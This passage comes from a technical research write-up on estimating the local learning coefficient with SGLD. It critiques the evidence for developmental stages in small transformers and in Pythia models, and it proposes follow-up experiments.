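Preconditioning does not keep the Pythia chains near the checkpoint either. It divides the step size by $\sqrt{v_{t,i}}+a$, which is almost certainly below 1 for a language model's tiny gradients and a small constant $a$, so the noise is at least as strong as in plain SGLD with the same $\epsilon$. For Pythia-1B, Urdshals and colleagues used $\epsilon=3\times10^{-5}$, $\gamma=300$ and 100 steps. With these settings, the formula for unconstrained directions gives a standard deviation of at least 0.044, and the localization limits it to about 0.058. The RMS weight is 0.024, so the displacement is 1.9 to 2.4 times the RMS weight. This is again calculated rather than measured,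 but it agrees with the loss-increase test, which uses neither the step size nor the size of the weights. The chains behind the published Pythia estimates very likely left the neighborhood of the checkpoint.

Estimates from chains that stray far from the trained model may still be useful, because a model's response to large disturbances could carry information about its structure. The sweep by Ji and colleagues, whose chains were certainly not local, gives some support for this. They trained a linear probe on the network's second layer to predict the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Over training, the wide-range estimates for single components rose and fell with the probe's accuracy, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.46 after adjustment for loss, weight size and training step. None of their local measurements correlated with it as strongly. The wide-range estimates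 also followed the quartic coefficient (0.50) but not the total curvature (−0.07), so they contain some information that curvature does not.

The same sweep shows how easily a wide-range estimate can reflect something much simpler. If every sampled model ends up at about the same poor loss $C$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda\approx n\beta\,(C-L(w^*)),$$

and its curve over training is the loss curve turned upside down. For the full model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss. A constant $C$ explained 86% or 92% of their variation, depending on the number of bracket types, though far less after step 2,000. Weight size matters too, since the same noise does less damage to larger weights. And the correlation of 0.46 with the probe concerns slow trends. Between neighboring checkpoints it was 0.02, which is a poor sign for anyone hoping to date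 a sudden change.

Running a narrow and a wide chain on Pythia-1B with the same ratio of $n\beta$ to $\gamma$ could settle the question. The soft count depends only on this ratio, so for a quadratic loss both chains would give the same estimate, and any difference would come from the wide chain leaving the region where the quadratic approximation holds. The wide chain would use the published values, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$. The narrow chain would use about 70,000 and 700,000, with a step size roughly 2,300 times smaller. It would need no more steps than the wide chain, because it would follow nearly the same path on a smaller scale. A high $n\beta$ normally magnifies minibatch noise and errors in the baseline, but using the KL divergence from the checkpoint as the loss in both chains would largely remove these problems, since the divergence and its gradient are zero at the checkpoint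 for every example.

Two more curves, one from chains run without the gradient and one of the checkpoints' own loss with its sign flipped, would show what the wide chain adds to simpler explanations. Scaling down the published time for Pythia-6.9B gives about half an hour on an H200 per estimate, so a curve of 20 checkpoints would take about 10 GPU-hours, and perhaps a third more with the KL loss. If the narrow and wide curves have the same shape, leaving the neighborhood does little harm to comparisons between checkpoints. If they differ and the wide curve also matches the one without gradients, the published estimates mainly measure how well each checkpoint withstands random noise.

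## How stages are read off the curve in small transformers

The evidence that LLC curves divide training into stages comes mainly from transformers with at most a few million parameters, where researchers can check each stage against what the network has learned. The main paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, follows two models through training.

One of the transformers is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads, no feed-forward blocks, and 3.36 million parameters. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, at a constant learning rate. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis, which gives about 500 points along the curve.

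The other model, with 51,717 parameters, learns linear regression. Each training sequence contains up to eight pairs, each with an input $x$ of four numbers and an output $y=t\cdot x$ plus noise. The vector $t$, called the task, is new in every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs, which is a simple form of in-context learning. Training took 500,000 steps, and the LLC curve has 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly and 90 logarithmically.

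### The plateau rule

The rule for placing stage boundaries borrows from the Bayesian picture, in which the posterior settles around one solution before it moves to the next. The researchers expected changes in larger networks to be more gradual, but still separated by brief pauses in the LLC curve. They look for the pauses as follows:

1. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint, using the same random noise and the same minibatches each time. This removes some of the jitter between neighboring points.
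2. Fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, to the estimates.
3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, $s(t)=d\hat\lambda/d\log t$.
4. Place a boundary wherever $s$ crosses zero, and wherever $|s|$ has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

A zero crossing is a peak or a trough of the curve. It counts as a plateau even if the curve is flat only for an instant, and its location is the same whether the slope is taken in $t$ or $\log t$. Whether a pause within a longer rise or fall counts as a plateau can depend on when it occurs. Since $s=t\,d\hat\lambda/dt$, a steady rise of 1 per 1,000 steps has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000, so the same rate of change can be within the tolerance early in training and exceed it later. Four of the eight boundaries in the two models are pauses of this kind, including the first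 one in each. The procedure is automatic once the checkpoint spacing, smoothing, time scale and tolerance are fixed, but the paper acknowledges that the boundaries depend on these choices.

### The language model's five stages

In the first stage, LM1 (steps 0 to 900), the LLC rises while the model learns bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which. The researchers measured this by the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the bigram frequencies in the training data, which reaches its minimum around the end of the stage, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

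The LLC rises again in LM2 (steps 900 to 6,500), as the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Supreme". To predict these, it needs to know the order of the preceding tokens. Before step 900, setting the model's position information to zero barely changes the loss, but from then on it raises the loss by a growing amount. The researchers also took 1,000 common sequences of each length and compared the loss on their last token with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The ratio of the two losses improves sharply for both lengths, so the model gains more on these sequences than it does from using context better in general.

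Over the next two stages, the model forms an induction circuit, which lets it continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text. For example, once "Dursley" has appeared as the tokens D, urs and ley, the model predicts urs after a later D. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. At each position, previous-token heads in the first layer pass on which token came just before. Induction heads in the second layer use that information to find which token followed the current one last time.

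During LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500), the LLC falls slightly, while two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the preceding token. In LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000), the LLC rises, and two second-layer heads start attending from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. The researchers measured both kinds of attention on random token sequences, where ordinary word patterns could not produce them. Over the same period, the loss at the 500th token of a text falls relative to the loss at the 50th, which shows the model is making better use of context.

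They found no significant change in LM5 (steps 17,000 to 50,000), where the LLC rises slightly. But the loss falls by 0.34 nats in this stage, nearly twice as much as in LM3, so the model must have learned something that doesn't show up in the stage division or the chosen measurements.

The induction circuit also develops across stage boundaries. Previous-token attention grows through both LM3 and LM4, and in some first-layer heads it already rises slightly in LM2. Near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before the attention patterns change, the weights of the future induction heads begin to align with the output of first-layer heads.

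### The regression model's five stages

In LR1 (steps 0 to 1,000), the LLC rises as the model learns to predict values near zero, the best guess without using the context. In LR2 (steps 1,000 to 40,000), it rises steeply as the model learns to infer the task.

The LLC then falls through LR3 (steps 40,000 to 126,000) and LR4 (steps 126,000 to 320,000). The loss barely changes, but the model gets worse at sequences with unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many weights in the final normalization layer, which rescale the signals just before the output, shrink toward zero. Later weights that receive only the signals rescaled by these near-zero weights can then vary more freely, which should lower the LLC. The researchers caution that this argument requires exact zeros and that other causes may contribute to the fall.

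LR5 (steps 320,000 to 500,000) has no known structural change. The curve rises by 3.56 during this stage, which is less than the typical standard deviation of 4.2 between sampler runs with different random seeds.

### How much the curve adds to the loss

An LLC boundary is most interesting where the loss does not already show one. If the sampled models' loss stays constant, the LLC estimate is just the loss curve turned upside down and rescaled, so this is the baseline for comparison, as it was for Pythia-1B. The last column below gives the change in the estimate that this baseline predicts for each stage, which is the published loss change multiplied by $-n\beta$, with $n\beta=21.7$ for the language model and 66.7 for the regression model.

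| Stage | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Change expected from the loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | +26.4 | +50.6 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | +22.5 | +26.5 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −1.57 | +3.9 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +8.62 | +8.7 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | +1.77 | +7.4 |
| LR1 | −0.32 | +21.4 | +21.3 |
| LR2 | −2.21 | +149 | +147 |
| LR3 | −0.07 | −12.3 | +4.7 |
| LR4 | −0.05 | −44.1 | +3.3 |
| LR5 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +1.9 |

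For LR1 and LR2, the two columns agree to within about 1%. The sampled networks had the same average loss at step 40,000 as at the start of training, so the rise in the LLC over these stages comes entirely from the fall in the trained network's loss. According to the paper, the boundaries at the end of LR1 and LR2 are clearly visible in the loss.

The agreement is just as close in LM4, the stage in which the induction heads form. The checkpoint improved by 0.40 nats, while the sampled models did not improve at all, so the size of the rise in the estimate is still what one would predict from the loss curve alone. The sampled models may have failed to improve because the induction circuit is too sensitive to the sampler's noise to keep working, which would be a real property of the loss landscape. The estimate rises by about 58 over the whole run. Unless it started out negative, the sampled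 models end up at least 2.7 nats worse than the final checkpoint, so these chains are not local either.

Falls in the estimate are much better evidence for the method, because the estimate subtracts the checkpoint's loss, and a drop in that loss can only push the estimate up. In LR4 the sampled models' mean loss drops by about 0.71 while the checkpoint's drops by 0.05, so the network became far more tolerant of noise with almost no change in performance. In LM3 the sampled models improve by about 0.25 nats and the checkpoint by 0.18. The difference is small, but the stage appears in all five language models that the researchers trained from different random starts.

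The learning rate may explain part of the fall in the regression model. It increased until step 250,000, and larger optimizer steps can push a network toward regions that tolerate noise. This cannot explain the fall in LM3, where the learning rate was constant.

The researchers also compared the regression model's LLC with its curvature, measured by the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The curvature showed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 it fell while the LLC kept rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC kept falling. They take this as evidence that the LLC detects kinds of degeneracy that curvature misses. The table suggests a simpler explanation for the first divergence: the LLC estimate kept rising because the loss kept falling. The second divergence is more convincing, since neither the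 loss nor the curvature explains the falling LLC.

### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll and colleagues studied a regression model that switches from one method to another during training. They restricted the training sequences to a fixed set of $M$ tasks, which leaves the model two good ways to predict. It can use ridge regression, a form of least squares that works for any task. Or it can memorize the $M$ tasks and average them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

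$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m},\qquad a_m=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The second method has a lower loss on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Models trained on very few tasks memorized them without first approaching ridge regression, and those trained on 362 or more stayed close to ridge regression until the end of training.

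Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off in the free-energy formula. As the number of tasks $M$ grows, memorizing them should require a higher LLC, while the improvement in loss over ridge regression shrinks, so the simpler ridge solution should persist for longer. To test this, they estimated the LLC of fully trained models. The estimate for memorizing models rose with $M$ and exceeded the ridge solution's at about the $M$ where the temporary ridge phase first appears.

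This is a nice result because the theory predicts in advance which of the two LLCs should be larger. Some details fit less well. The memorizing models' estimates stop rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the models only partly approximate the ideal method. The Bayesian theory also implies that models should eventually memorize for any finite $M$, which did not happen within these training runs. Because the test compares finished networks, it supports an explanation of the switch but does not show that one could find such a switch by looking for plateaus.

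### Curves for single attention heads

The loss is one number for the whole network, so it cannot show which part is changing. Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC curve for each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. The curves start out similar and then diverge. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone produced groups that matched the heads' functions: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorize sequences of tokens that often occur together, with or without gaps. In the second layer, LLCs were higher for heads that had memorized more of these sequences and lower for heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction.

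The match is impressive for a method that uses no information about what the heads do. But it covers only 16 heads, and the memorizing category contains every head that did not fit the other three categories.

Wang and colleagues also measured the heads' LLCs on computer code. The two induction heads had nearly identical final values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher value, the affected examples did involve more syntax and punctuation. Because they made the prediction before checking it, this is stronger evidence than most of the matches between stages and structure. However, measuring the LLC and disabling the head both involve damaging the head and observing the effect on the loss, so the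 two methods are not fully independent.

The head-level curves may also explain the dip in LM3. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. Around LM3 these estimates began to fall below those for real text, most of all in one group of heads that includes the first layer's memorizing heads. The network may be dropping some simple memorized patterns in these heads to free capacity for a mechanism that spans both layers. That would be consistent with a temporary fall in the whole network's LLC, although the LLCs of single heads do not sum to the network's.

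### Where the curve and the structure part ways

The same learning can accompany a rising LLC curve in one network and a falling curve in another. The clearest example is a one-layer language model trained alongside the two-layer one. At step 900, both models reach their best bigram score, begin to benefit from position information and start to improve on longer sequences. The LLC rises up to that point in the two-layer model but falls between steps 400 and 900 in the one-layer model, where step 900 is the second boundary rather than the first. The researchers did not closely investigate the fall, and they report no structural change at the one-layer model's first boundary. Part of the difference may come from the sampler, whose localization strength was 300 for the one-layer model and 100 for the two-layer model.

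Some changes also happen without a stage boundary. About halfway through LR2, the regression model stops getting better at using later examples to refine its estimate of the task, and its behavior on extreme inputs reverses direction more than once within the same stage. In three of the five language model training runs, LM5 splits into further stages, but the researchers draw no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training.

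The order of the work raises another doubt, because the researchers placed the boundaries first and then searched for changes in behavior and structure that coincided with them. Some of the measures came from earlier research on induction heads, which limited the researchers' freedom to choose. But a network changes in many ways during training, and the stages are long, so such a search will probably find something to match most boundaries. The researchers found nothing for two of the stages, which at least shows that they did not force a match.

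The first boundary may also result partly from the small vocabulary. The researchers suggest that having only 5,000 tokens makes the plateau after LM1 more prominent, because individual bigrams are more frequent than with a larger vocabulary. A large model with the usual 50,000 tokens or more might learn its bigrams without a visible plateau.

An earlier version of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025) had "Drives" in its title instead of "and". The new title fits the evidence better, because the paper calls its findings suggestive and leaves open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

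### Conditions for a stage boundary

The small-model results suggest conditions that a plateau in a larger model should meet before it counts as a stage boundary. The small models meet some of these conditions, such as agreement between training runs, but the published comparisons do not include the control run described in the last condition.

- The plateau spans several checkpoints and remains when every second one is left out. LM3 lasted for about 205 million tokens, which is only about 100 steps of Pythia's training, and most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.
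- It remains under reasonable changes to the smoothing, the tolerance and the time scale.
- The rises or falls on either side are larger than the variation between sampler runs with independent noise.
- It appears at more than one localization strength and inverse temperature.
- Separate training runs show it at about the same point.
- The mean loss of the sampled models, $\hat\lambda/(n\beta)+L(w^*)$, changes direction or speed there. If it stays constant on both sides, the boundary is one that the loss curve already contains.
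- It does not coincide with a change in the learning-rate schedule.
- A measure of structure or behavior that the researchers chose before seeing the curve changes at the same point, and the boundary is missing from a comparable run in which that structure cannot form. A one-layer attention-only model could serve as the control for induction heads, since the circuit needs two layers.

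## Distinct stages or gradual rise in models up to 6.9 billion parameters

The published LLC curves for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters show a gradual rise and no obvious stages. Urdshals and colleagues report that the estimate rises smoothly with training step in every model they measured except the three smallest, which have 14, 31 and 70 million parameters.

The gradual rise in these curves is only limited evidence against distinct stages. Urdshals and colleagues measured the curves to compare them with compression, and they did not apply the plateau rule or look for structural changes during training. Under that rule, a brief pause within a rise counts as a plateau, so a curve that looks smooth can still contain one. The models are also not independent cases, because Pythia's developers trained every size on the same data in the same order.

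If large models do have stages, the curves may not show them because the curves start too late, the sampler blurs the transitions, or many small transitions overlap.

### What happens before the first estimate

The curves run from step 2,000 to step 90,000, which is 62% of Pythia's training steps. But the plateau rule uses a logarithmic time scale, and on that scale the curves miss most of the period up to step 90,000. The step count doubles about 16.5 times between step 1 and step 90,000, and 11 of those doublings come before step 2,000. By step 2,000 the models have already read about 4.2 billion tokens.

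Some large changes in behavior begin earlier. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed the predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. At each checkpoint, they took the log-probability the model gave each of about 78,000 words in context. They then used linear regression to predict these values from three quantities: how common the word is, how probable it is after the four preceding words according to counts in a large text collection (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to that of its context.

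The regression coefficients go through the same three phases in every model. First, the word-frequency coefficient climbs sharply from about zero, while the 5-gram probability coefficient does not rise. Then the frequency coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply. Finally, all the coefficients begin to level off. Larger Pythia models generally reach each phase earlier than smaller ones.

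In models with at least 70 million parameters, the three quantities explain more than half of the variation in the log-probabilities from step 64 onward. The fit is best at the end of the first phase, when the frequency coefficient peaks, so this phase must be well under way by step 64. The LLC curves start at about 30 times that step number.

Induction heads are harder to date. Michaelov and colleagues cite findings that such heads form only after a model has learned the common word sequences in its training data, which gives an order but no step. The two-layer language model from the previous section provides a rough date, because its training used about 102,000 tokens per step and Pythia's used about 2.1 million. Matching the two by the number of tokens gives:

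| Point in the two-layer model's training | Step | Tokens | Pythia step with the same tokens | Nearest Pythia checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of LM1 (bigrams) | 900 | 92 million | 44 | 32 and 64 |
| End of LM2 (longer sequences) | 6,500 | 666 million | 317 | 256 and 512 |
| End of LM3 (previous-token heads) | 8,500 | 870 million | 415 | 256 and 512 |
| End of LM4 (induction heads) | 17,000 | 1.74 billion | 830 | 512 and 1,000 |
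| End of training | 50,000 | 5.12 billion | 2,440 | 2,000 and 3,000 |

Under this matching, all four boundaries come before the first LLC estimate for Pythia. That estimate falls in the equivalent of LM5, where the small model's LLC also rose slightly without any known structural change. So even if large models go through the same stages as small ones, we would expect a smooth curve from step 2,000 onward.

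But the timing may depend on the number of steps rather than tokens. In that case, three of the boundaries would fall at steps 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, well inside the measured range, and the smooth curves would be evidence against distinct stages. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on another text collection, with about half a million tokens per step, generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia did with two million, and so needed less than a quarter as many tokens. If Pythia also needs more than four times as many tokens as the two-layer model, its equivalent of LM4 would end at step 3,300 or later, just inside the measured range. However, larger Pythia models tend to go through the phases sooner, and the two-layer model has only 3.36 million parameters, so it may not be faster than Pythia.

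Measuring the earlier checkpoints would be of limited help, because an LLC curve through all 154 Pythia checkpoints could completely miss an equivalent of the dip in LM3. That dip is the small model's most informative feature, and the loss curve does not explain it. In Pythia, its equivalent would run from about step 317 to step 415. Pythia's developers released checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, so there is no checkpoint between 256 and 512.

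Late phases in small models might also explain why the curves for the three smallest Pythia models are not smooth, since some of their early changes could extend past step 2,000. Training instability could be another cause. Urdshals and colleagues suspect it in the 14-million-parameter model at step 90,000, and their rounding algorithm also failed at that step for the 70-million-parameter model. Each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters has nine additional training runs with different random seeds, which could help distinguish a real stage from an accident of one run. Estimating the coefficient at 20 checkpoints from ten runs of all three sizes would take about a day on one H200, based on scaling down the published time for Pythia-6.9B.

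### What the sampler could miss

Random sampling error is probably not hiding a large jump, because it would make the curves jagged. A consistent bias is a more serious possibility.

The sampler's wide displacements may contribute to the gradual rise, but they cannot fully explain it. The chains in the two-layer language model also ended far from the checkpoint in loss, and that model's curve still had four boundaries. Most of that curve's rise, however, came from the fall in the checkpoint's own loss. At $n\beta=30$, the setting used for Pythia, every 0.1-nat drop in the checkpoint's loss raises the estimate by 3 if the sampled models' loss stays the same. A language model's loss normally falls smoothly after the first few thousand steps, so an estimate that depends mostly on the checkpoint's loss will rise smoothly regardless of what happens inside the network.

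The coarse settings could also hide new structure. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, the soft count has its threshold at a curvature of 10. Suppose that a new mechanism suddenly constrains 100 directions, each with a curvature of 0.1. The true coefficient rises by 50, but the soft count rises by only

$$100\times\frac12\times\frac{30\times0.1}{30\times0.1+300}\approx0.5.$$

Nobody would notice this in an estimate of several hundred. A mechanism with steep curvature would still show up, so the settings hide only some transitions.

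Short chains, which miss shallow directions, make the problem worse. Ji and colleagues checked whether the chains had settled in their SGLD sweep over the components of Pythia-1B, which used 160 steps for each attention head or feed-forward block. In 90.5% of cases, the average loss was still higher over the last 30 draws than over the 30 before them. Averaging only these last 60 draws, instead of the whole chain, typically made the estimate almost twice as large. The ranking of the components barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. Unfinished chains thus distort the size of the estimates much more than their order, which is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between checkpoints. But both versions come from the same short chains, so they may miss the same shallow directions.

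A detail of how Urdshals and colleagues loaded the models could remove one kind of transition altogether. Their software merges each normalization weight into the weights of the following layer, which leaves the network's function unchanged but alters its parameters. Suppose that a normalization weight $g$ is zero and multiplies $n$ later weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, not all of them zero. If the data constrain every product $gw_j$, the excess loss near this point is

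$$K=\sum_{j=1}^n (g w_j)^2.$$

Before merging, only $g$ is constrained, so $\lambda=1/2$. After merging, the parameters are the products $v_j=gw_j$, the loss is $\sum_j v_j^2$, and $\lambda=n/2$. In the small regression model, the LLC fell for more than half of training while many normalization weights shrank toward zero. If the sampler ran on the merged weights, as the description of the Pythia models suggests, this kind of fall could not appear in the Pythia curves.

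### Many small transitions at once

A large model could also have abrupt transitions that are correctly measured but too numerous to see separately. Suppose each new structure raises the LLC at a steady rate while it forms, structures start forming at random times, and an average of $k$ are forming at any moment. The number forming at once then follows a Poisson distribution. The curve is flat only when that number is zero, which happens a fraction $e^{-k}$ of the time. The curve is therefore flat for 37% of training when $k=1$, 5% when $k=3$, and less than 0.005% when $k=10$.

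The slope would still fluctuate, because the number of structures in progress has a relative standard deviation of $1/\sqrt k$. This is 32% at $k=10$, which careful measurements might detect, and 10% at $k=100$. A bigger network presumably builds more structures at once, so its curve should be smoother. This explanation is consistent with the smooth curves above 70 million parameters, but so are two others, the late phases and the suspected instability of the smaller models.

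Estimates for single components could distinguish transitions that overlap in the estimate for the whole model. In the two-layer language model, the curves for individual attention heads diverged according to what the heads had learned. Pythia-1B is the only billion-parameter model with comparable measurements throughout training.

### Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints

Ji and colleagues measured the components of Pythia-1B on their bracket-matching task at every released checkpoint, including those before step 2,000. They did not apply the plateau rule, but the turning points in their curves can be compared with the conditions for a stage.

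The full-model SGLD estimates are the closest to an ordinary LLC curve. Their correlation with the negative of the checkpoint's loss is 0.99, so they are unlikely to show a boundary between stages that the loss curve lacks.

For single components, the SGLD estimates track the overall growth of a learned feature but not when that growth happens. The feature is the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A linear probe for it explains 3% of the variation at the start of training and 68% at its best. Across the checkpoints with stored chains, the typical component's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the probe's accuracy. The correlation falls to 0.59 when the trend over time is removed, and is only 0.05 for changes between adjacent checkpoints.

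The low figure for changes may partly reflect noise, since Ji and colleagues used only two short chains for each estimate. If the true change between checkpoints is small, the difference between two noisy estimates is mostly noise. Their measurements of total curvature are precise enough to compare step by step. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of setting its output to zero.

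That correlation is weak evidence about individual components, though, because replacing a component's own zeroing effect with the median effect across the whole model gives almost the same value, 0.50. Across pairs of components, the median rank correlation is 0.91 between their curvature curves and 0.47 between the curves of their zeroing effects. Components therefore gain and lose importance on different schedules, as overlapping transitions would require, but their curvature mostly follows a trend shared across the whole model.

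In this shared trend, the total curvature of every component falls during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and then rises again late. The plateau rule would place a stage boundary at the lowest point, but the location of that point depends on the unit of displacement. Ji and colleagues mainly used the size of the weights at the final checkpoint as the unit, but for seven components they also used the size at each checkpoint. The table gives half the sum of the curvatures for three feed-forward blocks in both units.

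| Feed-forward block | Unit | Step 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Final weights | 5.89 | 5.09 | 0.465 | 0.114 | 0.064 | 0.191 |
| First layer | Current weights | 0.357 | 0.359 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.191 |
| Third layer | Final weights | 2.80 | 1.40 | 0.344 | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.506 |
| Third layer | Current weights | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.123 | 0.345 | 0.506 |
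| Twelfth layer | Final weights | 1.07 | 0.323 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| Twelfth layer | Current weights | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.161 |

At these six checkpoints, six of the seven components reach their lowest value after step 2,000 when measured in final weights, but only the first layer's feed-forward block does when measured in current weights. Both units are reasonable, since the first matches the localization term, in which $\gamma$ penalizes the same raw distance at every checkpoint, and the second accounts for the growth of the weights. But a stage boundary caused by a change in the network's structure should not move by thousands of steps when the unit changes.

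The first row adds to the concern about coverage because the largest change in the table, an elevenfold drop, occurs between steps 512 and 2,000, with only one checkpoint in between, at step 1,000.

The late rise in curvature is even less likely to reflect new structure in the component that shows it, because it came mainly from changes in the component's input. To find the source of the rise, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combine weights from two neighboring checkpoints in their sample. They divided the weights into three groups: the component's own, those that determine its input, and the rest, mostly in later layers. Taking each group from either the earlier or the later checkpoint gives eight models. They then calculated each group's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the groups could be swapped. In the rise from step 8,000 on, the weights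 that determine the input accounted for a median share of 1.08. The component's own weights accounted for −0.23, meaning that by themselves they would have lowered its curvature.

The quartic coefficient has an earlier turning point. Its ratio to half the total curvature, which describes how far the loss departs from a parabola as the displacement grows, peaks between steps 128 and 512 and then decays. The peak falls within the range where token matching puts the small model's stages, but the checkpoints there are too sparse to fix its shape. Its timing also depends on the unit. For the first layer's feed-forward block, the ratio falls from 19 at step 512 to 0.8 at step 2,000 when measured in final weights, but rises from 2.6 to 4.6 over the same steps when measured in current weights.

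When $n\beta/\gamma$ is one million, the soft count is closer to what the LLC is supposed to capture, because it behaves more like a count of constrained directions than a sum of curvature. Its changes are also more specific to each component. For the 118 components outside the bracket-matching circuit, changes in the count had a median partial rank correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of zeroing the same component. For the 26 components in the circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. According to Ji and colleagues, the circuit's components gain influence by having stronger effects along directions that the data already constrain, so the count does not grow with their influence. If other circuits develop in this way, even an accurate LLC curve could stay flat while an important mechanism becomes stronger.

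Curves for single components can also miss a structure that several components share. The eight attention heads in the first layer back one another up, so removing all of them does far more damage than expected from removing each one separately. Between checkpoints, changes in the sum of their curvatures correlate with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in the joint effect (0.03).

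None of these turning points meets the conditions for a stage. Ji and colleagues repeated the curvature measurements on new bracket strings and obtained almost identical trajectories, with a rank correlation of 0.997, so the choice of strings does not explain the curves. But all the results come from one training run, and there is no comparison run in which the circuit cannot form. The model also learns bracket matching gradually and only partly, so its performance on the task has no sudden change that could be matched to a stage boundary.

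The curvature results raise a question about the smooth LLC curve for Pythia-1B. A network's total curvature is the sum of the curvature of its parts, and in final weights, curvature falls between steps 2,000 and 8,000 in nearly all the components that Ji and colleagues list. An LLC estimate under strong localization should follow total curvature, but the published estimate for Pythia-1B rises over this period. The difference between brackets and ordinary text may explain the mismatch, but the published curve could equally reflect something other than the local shape of the loss.

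### An experiment that could find a boundary

A good first test could use existing models. For their study of behavioral phases, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small language models and released 73 checkpoints of each, all from the first 4,000 steps. Six are transformers with Pythia's architecture and 160 million parameters, the smallest size for which the published LLC curve is smooth. The others are six Mamba and six RWKV models, which have no attention heads. Each of the six random seeds was used for one model of each architecture, and those three models were trained on the same text in the same order.

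These models cover the missing period with enough checkpoints and seeds. At about half a million tokens per step, the equivalents of the small model's boundaries would fall near steps 180, 1,270, 1,660 and 3,320. The regression coefficients can also be used to predict a boundary in advance, since the frequency coefficient should peak during the first plateau of the LLC curve. If that plateau comes from learning word statistics, it should appear in all three architectures, which go through the same behavioral phases. A later boundary caused by induction heads should be missing from Mamba and RWKV, unless they learn to copy repeated sequences at the same time by other means. At ten minutes per estimate, the 438 transformer checkpoints would take about 73 hours on an H200.

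Testing for distinct stages in a billion-parameter model requires new training runs, but they can be short. Training a model of Pythia-1B's size for 5,000 steps covers 10.5 billion tokens and takes about 44 hours on an H200 at 40% of its rated speed. Three runs with different seeds would show whether a stage boundary recurs. Saving ten checkpoints per doubling of the step count from step 16 onward gives 83 per run, about four of which would fall within the equivalent of the LM3 dip.

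The comparison run should use a model of the same size, trained on the same data, that cannot form an induction circuit. Restricting every attention head to the token embeddings, without the output of earlier layers, would ensure this. Such a model will have a higher loss, so the runs should be compared on whether a stage boundary appears, not on the height of the curve.

All checkpoints should share one set of sampler settings, chosen for the earliest checkpoint rather than the last. At step 0, the two units in the table above give values that differ by factors of 16, 22 and 38. Each factor is the square of the weights' growth during training, so the weights in those blocks grew roughly four- to sixfold. A $\gamma$ of 700,000, which limits the displacement to 0.05 of the typical weight at the end of training, would allow 0.2 to 0.3 of the typical weight at the start. Keeping the limit at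 0.05 at the start requires a $\gamma$ of up to about 27 million. At the published ratio of $n\beta$ to $\gamma$, a $\gamma$ of 27 million gives an $n\beta$ of 2.7 million.

The loss for these chains should be the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. This takes the checkpoint's own loss out of the estimate, so a boundary could not simply be the loss curve turned upside down. An estimate of 200 would correspond to a divergence of only 0.00007 nats, which calls for high numerical precision. Three sets of chains would be enough:

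- narrow chains at these settings;
- narrow chains with $\gamma$ tripled, to show how much of a rise could come from general sharpening;
- wide chains at the published settings, with the ordinary loss.

For every chain, the researchers should record the displacement relative to the current weights and the KL divergence on text the chain has not used. A narrow estimate would count only if that divergence stays below 0.02 nats, the limit that Ji and colleagues used. The experiment, including three training runs and the comparison run, would take roughly 800 GPU-hours, about half the GPU-hours projected for measuring every Pythia-6.9B checkpoint with three sampler seeds.

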